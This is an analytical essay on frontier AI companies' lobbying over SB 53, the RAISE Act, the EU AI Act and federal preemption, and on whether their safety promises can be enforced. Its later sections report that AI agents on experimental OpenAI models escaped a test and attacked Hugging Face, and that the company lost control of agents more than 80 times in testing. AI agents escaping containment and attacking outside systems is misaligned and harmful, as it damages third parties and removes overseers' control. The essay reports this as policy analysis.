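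Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, after the audit requirement was removed, and said the bill would formalize practices that it and other frontier companies already followed. OpenAI did not endorse it. In August it had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets state officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of California's incident reports. OpenAI and Meta spoke well of the law after Newsom signed it, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

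The law required less than Anthropic's own policy did at the time, since it does not require a pause, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks and would have given up little, but neither endorsed the bill before it passed.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said at the time that the company had no official position, but that he thought the bill was too broad and worried about its effect on smaller firms.

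Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with language modeled on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and added a state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

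In June 2026 Amodei listed New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. That is the company's own account, and Anthropic supported the weakened version of the RAISE Act much more clearly than the strict one.

Of the laws that passed, the RAISE Act was weakened the most before it became law. Industry groups had lobbied against it, and a month before Governor Hochul signed it, a political committee with money from the AI industry announced that it would campaign against the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. No public document shows which request persuaded Hochul to seek the changes. The timing suggests that industry pressure may have influenced her, but she also had an ordinary reason to want the same rules as California.

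### The European Union kept its binding rules

Companies had less success in Europe. The AI Act began in 2021 as a law about risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and legislators then had to decide how to treat general-purpose models. In a 2022 document that *Time* magazine published the next year, OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

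European developers had more influence over their own governments. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha objected to binding rules on general-purpose models, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on voluntary codes of conduct instead. The binding rules stayed in the Act. OpenAI got part of what it had asked for, because the Act does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default.

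A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, though Google warned that the Act and the code might slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act, but Meta still has to obey the Act.

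Under the safety chapter, a company may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. The company has wide discretion because it chooses those criteria itself. But the chapter has no explicit equivalent of the competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, so on paper both companies accepted a firmer commitment in Europe than they had made on their own.

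| Law | What companies asked for | What happened to the text | Compared with the companies' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Anthropic wanted no new agency and few penalties before harm; OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted no bill | Legislators made many of Anthropic's changes | Similar in substance to the strictest, with audits and state enforcement added |
| SB 53 | OpenAI wanted credit for following EU or federal arrangements | Legislators removed outside audits | Less than Anthropic's, since it requires no pause |
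| RAISE Act | Industry groups opposed the strict version | Legislators removed the ban on risky releases and cut the fines | Close to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and code | OpenAI wanted no automatic high-risk label; Mistral opposed binding rules on general-purpose models | The binding duties stayed | More than frameworks with a competitor clause |

### The fight over state laws

Congress had not acted, so the states' laws were the only American rules written for frontier models, and federal preemption of them became the companies' main goal. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support it. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to agree.

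Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei argued ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology and that the freeze could leave nobody actively overseeing it. He asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

The freeze contained no regulations on the issues in the 2023 White House commitments, so it could not have released any company from them. Companies that lobbied for it wanted fewer rules for the usual reasons, not to end their commitments.

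By 2026 the proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preemption of state laws. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Most of what the system needed to work had yet to be built, and policymakers would have to do much of the building. A law in that form could override state rules long before the federal rules had any practical effect.

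That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its main duties, which vary with the size of the developer, are risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill had not reached a full House vote by mid-September. None of the other AI bills that cleared committee that summer had either, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

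### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI-focused network of these committees, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework and opposes separate state rules. Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards, and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026.

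Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked this spending for The Intercept. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), much of Leading the Future's money came from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. The executive is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The donations are personal, so they do not commit OpenAI to the super PAC's positions, but they are still relevant.

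The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. About 42 percent of that, $21.3 million, went to one race, Alex Bores's campaign for a New York City seat in Congress. That total includes spending both for and against him. Bores lost in June, and told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Other legislators could plainly see from the race that sponsoring an AI bill might hurt their own chances of election. It is unknown whether any of them softened a bill as a result, and the RAISE Act was already law.

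Leading the Future then held back, spending only $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26 while its network had $34 million in cash. It also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it was celebrating a rival's defeat and is itself backed largely by an AI company. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election, and the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of them. Her figures combine the two industries, and most of the money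 in those races probably came from crypto, because Leading the Future had spent so little on the general election.

### What the companies asked Congress for in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency. That month, Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules, and pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed governments and banks. He wanted outsiders to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

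Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the CEO's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. A company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass soon, as ExxonMobil's lobbyist had boasted about the carbon tax. But Anthropic had also prepared legislative text to offer to Congress.

On September 12 Amodei called for slower development, and the leaders of three rival companies agreed within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Musk ("Dario is right") and Altman, who agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". It also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. None of them endorsed a bill. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on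 someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal, and almost any licensing system would look attractive to a developer by comparison.

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and that Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him. It also describes a longer history of inaction, quoting Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, who said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". This makes it harder to credit or blame the companies for the lack of a federal AI law.

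#### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked

Warner tried to pass a bill on September 29, the day the companies signed their accord with Trump. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident threatened national security.

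Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. The bill did not yet have a number. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and said he was working on his own bill with senators from both parties. Because one objection was enough to block Warner's request, we can infer little about how many senators would have voted for the bill.

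Roll Call does not report that any company asked Cruz to object to the bill or to let it through. The companies' leaders were at lunch in the White House that day, and any of them could have publicly supported the bill. Doing so would have tested how firm the September 12 endorsements were.

#### Anthropic's leaked draft

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a confidential bill, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

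Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

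The evaluators were also a weak point. They would have registered with the Commerce Department but certified themselves, and the developers could have paid them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete to offer the cheapest, least bothersome audit. The department could not have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model.

In return, Anthropic's draft would have preempted SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as the FRONTIER Act would. But the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Hashim concluded that it would arguably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He thought its provisions on security, models that escape containment and automated research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

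Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the bill represented the proposals Anthropic had advocated since June. That is hard to accept for the provisions on evaluators, because Amodei's June essay said the government should authorize and inspect any private evaluators. Anthropic had a better case on the courts, since the same essay asked for protection against political favoritism and a judge provides some. Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch". He also quotes Mowshowitz's less charitable reading, that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce them against everyone.

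A court was also closer to what Cruz had said he wanted. If Anthropic was trying to write a bill that his committee would pass, some of the bill's weakness may have been a concession to him, though no public evidence confirms or rules this out.

Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. Stanciuc treats this as a promise to rewrite only that part. By the end of November Amodei was arguing for a federal law that left states free to go further in most areas. Public criticism seems to have moved Anthropic's position a long way in six weeks, so the draft might have stayed as it was if nobody had leaked it.

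#### November's proposals

The legislation in Amodei's November essay included a wait of 60 to 90 days between models, outside auditors, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block training as well as releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that other companies spoke up within hours. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each developer proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

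Brockman argued for binding limits in the same year that he helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of the RAISE Act. He may have changed his mind, or he may object to state laws but not federal ones. OpenAI has consistently taken the second position since SB 1047, which is convenient for the company as long as Congress doesn't act.

### Two opposite charges of capture

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan's costs are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a company whose main product is a single family of models. He said the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

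A fixed compliance cost can favor large companies over small ones. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. If the start-up closes or sells itself as a result, the large company has one less competitor.

Whether the charge fits depends on whom the law covers. Sacks had raised this issue in October about Anthropic's leaked draft, which classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (steps of arithmetic) as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He had a point, because a fixed threshold would cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. California's law sets its threshold ten times higher and reserves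 its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A federal bill could easily do the same, which would answer most of his objection. It would not satisfy safety advocates, who worry that people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

OpenAI, Google and Meta's opposition to SB 1047 also counts against Sacks's theory. If costly rules protect large developers, the three companies should have welcomed a bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million.

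Safety advocates make the opposite accusation, that companies seek rules too weak to matter. Hashim feared that Anthropic's October draft could forestall stronger regulation when Congress seemed unusually open to it. The draft's high bar for blocking a model and its self-certified evaluators fit this accusation well, as does the ten-year freeze of 2025, which would have burdened nobody. OpenAI's request for credit under SB 53 fits it only partly, because a developer would still have had to follow the European code or accept federal testing.

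In the same week, critics accused Anthropic's October draft of burdening start-ups and of being too weak. They could both be right about different parts of it, since a law can impose paperwork on hundreds of start-ups and still be unable to stop the one model that matters. The November plan is much harder to describe as weak. Sacks's charge about start-ups might still apply, depending on where the thresholds lie, which the text of a bill would have to show.

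Amodei has replied several times to the charge that regulation he supports would burden rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in August on a dispute that began with a podcast, on which the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called that "hubristic". In a post on X, Amodei rejected as a "false choice" the idea that regulation must concentrate AI in a few hands while its absence spreads AI widely. He added that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Many do, but that doesn't answer the narrower complaint about fixed costs. Anthropic's support for exempting small companies is a better reply to that complaint.

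In September, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI paused training that month, and Anthropic announced its own delay on the day it published the November plan. The pauses were short, and Sacks could fairly say that they made little difference. But a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would not have slowed itself down first. Sacks also has his own interests here, since he is a venture capitalist and many of the start-ups he defends are the kind that venture capital firms invest in.

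Neither charge yet meets the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for capture. There is good evidence that companies tried to weaken particular texts, especially SB 1047 and the state powers that Anthropic's draft would have removed. But nobody has shown that a company's efforts caused the weakening of the laws that passed, and the federal proposals have not become law.

### Did companies with stricter promises lobby differently?

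The companies with firmer safety commitments appear, at first sight, to have been more supportive of AI laws. Anthropic made the firmest promise to pause, and it gave SB 1047 lukewarm support when its main rivals opposed it. It also endorsed SB 53 before it passed, campaigned against the proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and funded super PACs that favor regulation. Meta, which published no safety framework until 2025, opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European code of practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind fall between Anthropic and Meta in both the firmness of their commitments and their support for regulation.

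Musk's support for SB 1047 does not fit the pattern, and neither does Anthropic's history. Anthropic's promise was strictest in July 2024, when the company asked California to remove most penalties that would apply before any harm occurred. It loosened the promise in February 2026 and four months later asked for a government power to block releases. If a strict promise made a company want a strict law, Anthropic should have wanted the stricter law in 2024. But the models had also become far more dangerous by 2026, which is the reason Amodei gives for the change, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the promise either.

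Most of the differences between companies have other plausible explanations. Meta gives models away, so a law that makes developers responsible for later misuse affects it most. Google and Microsoft have large businesses in Europe and long experience with its regulators. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and recruit people who share their concern, so the company would probably write a strict policy and support strict laws even if neither influenced the other. With half a dozen companies and at least as many motives, no statistical method could separate the motives. Internal documents might reveal them, as they did for Philip Morris, but no court has yet forced a frontier company to release its lobbying files.

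The companies' differing positions on AI laws reveal little about promises that end when a law passes. Their safety frameworks have no such clause. The White House commitments of 2023 do, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the same text, so the clause cannot explain why, a year later, Anthropic was negotiating over SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta were trying to stop it.

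## Can anyone hold a company to such a promise?

Outsiders can hold a frontier AI company to parts of its safety policy, but usually only until the company rewrites them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow their own published frameworks. The law lets them loosen those frameworks if they publish the new text and a reason for the change. By early December no court had penalized a company under this law. No such law covers promises like Microsoft's on facial recognition, so enforcing them depends on the company's own rules, public pressure, or the general law against deceiving people.

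### What makes a promise believable

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people must give up the freedom to change their minds if they want others to believe they will do something they will later be tempted not to do. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has good reason to expect a fight. Schelling also observed that companies benefit from the fact that they can be sued, because few people would lend to a company that no court could force to repay.

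Oliver Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments* applied similar reasoning to business deals. Suppose a supplier is considering building a $10 million plant that would be useful to only one buyer. The buyer promises to keep ordering, but the supplier would lose its investment if the orders stopped. The buyer can make its promise believable by handing over something worth $10 million that it forfeits if it cancels. Williamson called this a hostage. He also saw that the supplier may look for an excuse to keep the hostage, so the safest kind is something the buyer values highly and the supplier has little use for.

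Suppose a pause would cost an AI developer $2 billion. If the developer cares only about money, it will keep a promise to pause only if breaking the promise would make it lose something worth more than that. It must also have no easy way to avoid the loss, such as rewriting the promise a week before it would have to pause.

Someone also has to find out what the company did. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, tests whether an outside body can see a company's conduct, make the company justify it, and impose consequences. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and considered the frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest design. The US regime for medical devices did much better because the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can later withdraw its permission. Rost made all the ratings alone, and another analyst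 might disagree on the closer ones, but the difference between these two cases is clear.

### The company's own rules

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the RSP, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The trustees can therefore advise against a change but cannot veto it. The 2024 version had the same procedure, which did not prevent the rewrite of February 2026.

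The trustees have more power over some decisions about models. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report containing that argument. But the board could remove that requirement from the policy without the Trust's agreement.

Anthropic has also given its staff and outsiders ways to check on it. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether the company's decisions were safe, so Anthropic could pass by following every step even if it reached a bad conclusion.

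OpenAI's 2025 framework gives its chief executive more control than Anthropic's policy does. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's board must approve a loosened policy before it takes effect, while OpenAI's board has to step in to stop one. If the board trusts the chief executive, the result will probably be the same under either rule.

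Boards also have reason to hesitate before enforcing an expensive pause. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety promise, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale. But directors considering a pause would still remember the employees' threat and Altman's return.

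OpenAI has made one set of promises that it cannot rewrite alone. It needed the cooperation of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure its business in 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized." Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, describes the agreement as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This is closer to Schelling's burned bridge, a commitment made by removing the option to retreat, than anything in a voluntary policy. However, OpenAI has already received its restructuring, so the state has nothing left to withhold and would have to go to court to enforce the agreement.

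### Customers and staff

There is little evidence that companies lose customers when they withdraw a promise. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise on February 4, 2025. Its parent company's shares fell about 7 percent the next day, but the parent company had also just reported disappointing cloud growth, which is the more likely cause. No major customer is known to have left over the change, and nothing like the 2018 protest followed.

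Losing staff is a more believable threat. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the following May that the research team had never received it. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic, a rival. OpenAI lost people who were very hard to replace, but it still disbanded the team, and the number of people using ChatGPT kept growing.

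Critics attacked Anthropic for its rewrite in 2026, but no public evidence shows that it lost customers or many staff as a result. Some damage would be hard to see. For example, a researcher might never apply for a job, or a legislator might stop believing the company. Nobody has compared companies that withdrew promises with similar companies that kept them, so we can't tell from these examples how much withdrawing a promise usually hurts a company.

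Staff can also tell outsiders about a violation, which may matter more than their resignations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees to report catastrophic risks and breaches of the law's disclosure rules, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the law's protection against retaliation mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the company has skipped a required test may have no protection under this law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the protection.

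### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under the policy it adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices, such as what to buy. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The agency has used this power against broken privacy promises for more than twenty years. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offense, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

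A company cannot always escape a promise by changing its policy. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the reading program Hooked on Phonics, of renting out customers' data after promising not to, and then rewriting its privacy policy to allow it. The FTC argued that the new policy could not apply to data collected under the old one. Gateway Learning settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. But those customers had given the company something in return for its promise. It is hard to say who has done that for a promise to pause AI development, except perhaps employees who took a job because of it.

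The wording of a promise determines what someone would have to prove. These examples are invented.

| What the company tells the public | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|
| "We test dangerous models in a sealed environment" | The environment was not sealed |
| "We will pause if a model fails this test" | The company went ahead while the promise was in force, or never meant to keep it |
| "We intend to pause if a model fails this test" | The company had no such intention when it wrote this |
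| "We plan to pause, but may revise this policy" | Very little, if the company announces the revision |

The 2023 White House commitments use "intend", and every version of the RSP has warned that it would change. Such wording can be honest, because a company cannot foresee what safety will require in five years. It also makes a lawsuit much harder, since a reasonable reader would know that the company might change its mind.

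Microsoft's promise on facial recognition would also be difficult to enforce, because if the company resumed sales after a mild law passed, someone would have to prove in court that the law was not "grounded in human rights".

#### State law

Most states have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law is unusually broad, covering business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. In 2002 the state's highest court let a suit go ahead over Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though many of those statements were in press releases and letters, not advertisements. A company could face the same kind of claim over its public account of its safety practices.

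The state can collect up to $2,500 for each violation, and a misleading statement that reaches many people can count as many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

Private plaintiffs have a harder task, because they must show that they lost money or property. In September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under this law over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The nonprofit claims it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its founder said it went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not sued. A promise to pause would usually have no obvious plaintiff,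 because it protects the public at large.

That suit relies on California's computer crime law, so it can succeed without proof that OpenAI broke a promise. It also uses a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, brought claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

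Other governments are using deception law against AI companies too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October the FTC was also investigating OpenAI and other developers.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a frontier model must write, publish, and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also cover catastrophic risks, such as the death of more than 50 people or $1 billion in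 damage.

Companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so each has to do only what it promised, whether that is pausing at a certain threshold or just holding a meeting.

Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have followed their framework. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

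A company must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, which nobody has to approve.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first applied the standard to a new model. If SB 53 had been in force and the change had been material, the new text would have been lawful, and Anthropic could have waited until 22 days after the model's release to explain the change.

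Only the attorney general can sue developers for the law's penalties, which depend on how serious a violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A court would have to find 2,000 violations and impose the maximum penalty for each to match the hypothetical $2 billion cost of a pause.

So the fine is far too small to serve as Williamson's hostage. A violation might still cost a company more than the fine, since a court's finding that it had broken its own safety rules could alarm customers and help people suing it over something else. But the public record on withdrawn promises gives little reason to expect sales to fall much.

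The state also has to notice violations. Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The office will need them because most of the evidence about whether a company ran a test properly is inside the company.

### The accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in a dispute that could have become the law's first test (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI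 had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

A company that writes its own rules can word one ambiguously and later explain what it meant. A court would not have to accept the explanation, but it would have to decide whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable, and no case has reached that point.

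The September accusation concerned OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. This accusation is a better test of the law because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The attorney general has not announced a penalty over either accusation.

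#### The Hugging Face suit

In July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. One reason the attack wasn't covered is that SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it, but only when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

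California sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community, but not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the same two claims. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it sue over practices that violate other laws.

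The deception claim is mostly about facts, so it is easier to prove than a broken promise about the future. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, even as it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state can show that those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, failing to follow them is the kind of violation SB 53 was written to punish, whether or not anyone was hurt.

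The state probably relied on older laws for practical reasons. It wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants OpenAI to give up money it gained from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out over something every major lab had found.

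The case also shows how hard it is to get information from a company. Bonta's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, and the complaint says the company returned mostly public material, blog posts and redacted documents. It did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A customer or journalist has very little chance of learning what happened in those tests if a state attorney general struggles to find out.

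In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Do companies promise less when a promise binds them?

A company that expects to meet a safety goal four times out of five can safely announce it as an ambition, but it may leave the goal out of a document if a state can fine it for failing to comply. Enforcement could therefore make companies' promises more reliable but also lead them to promise less.

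After the 2002 ruling, Nike decided not to publish its next corporate responsibility report because its statements could become evidence in court. It settled the case in 2003 for $1.5 million. In 2005 it published a report that disclosed more than before, including a list of its suppliers' factories.

The evidence about AI is harder to interpret. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, which fits the idea that companies retreat from promises a state can enforce. But Anthropic had already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its duties under SB 53, and the RSP remained its voluntary policy. The promise to pause was therefore not obviously exposed to SB 53's fines for breaking a framework, so the law gave Anthropic little reason to drop it.

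Separating the two documents benefits the public by letting a company promise more in its voluntary policy than it would dare to put in a legal one. The disadvantage is that the company can keep the legal document at the minimum the law requires while freely changing the voluntary one, and people who have heard of the RSP may assume that it is the one California enforces.

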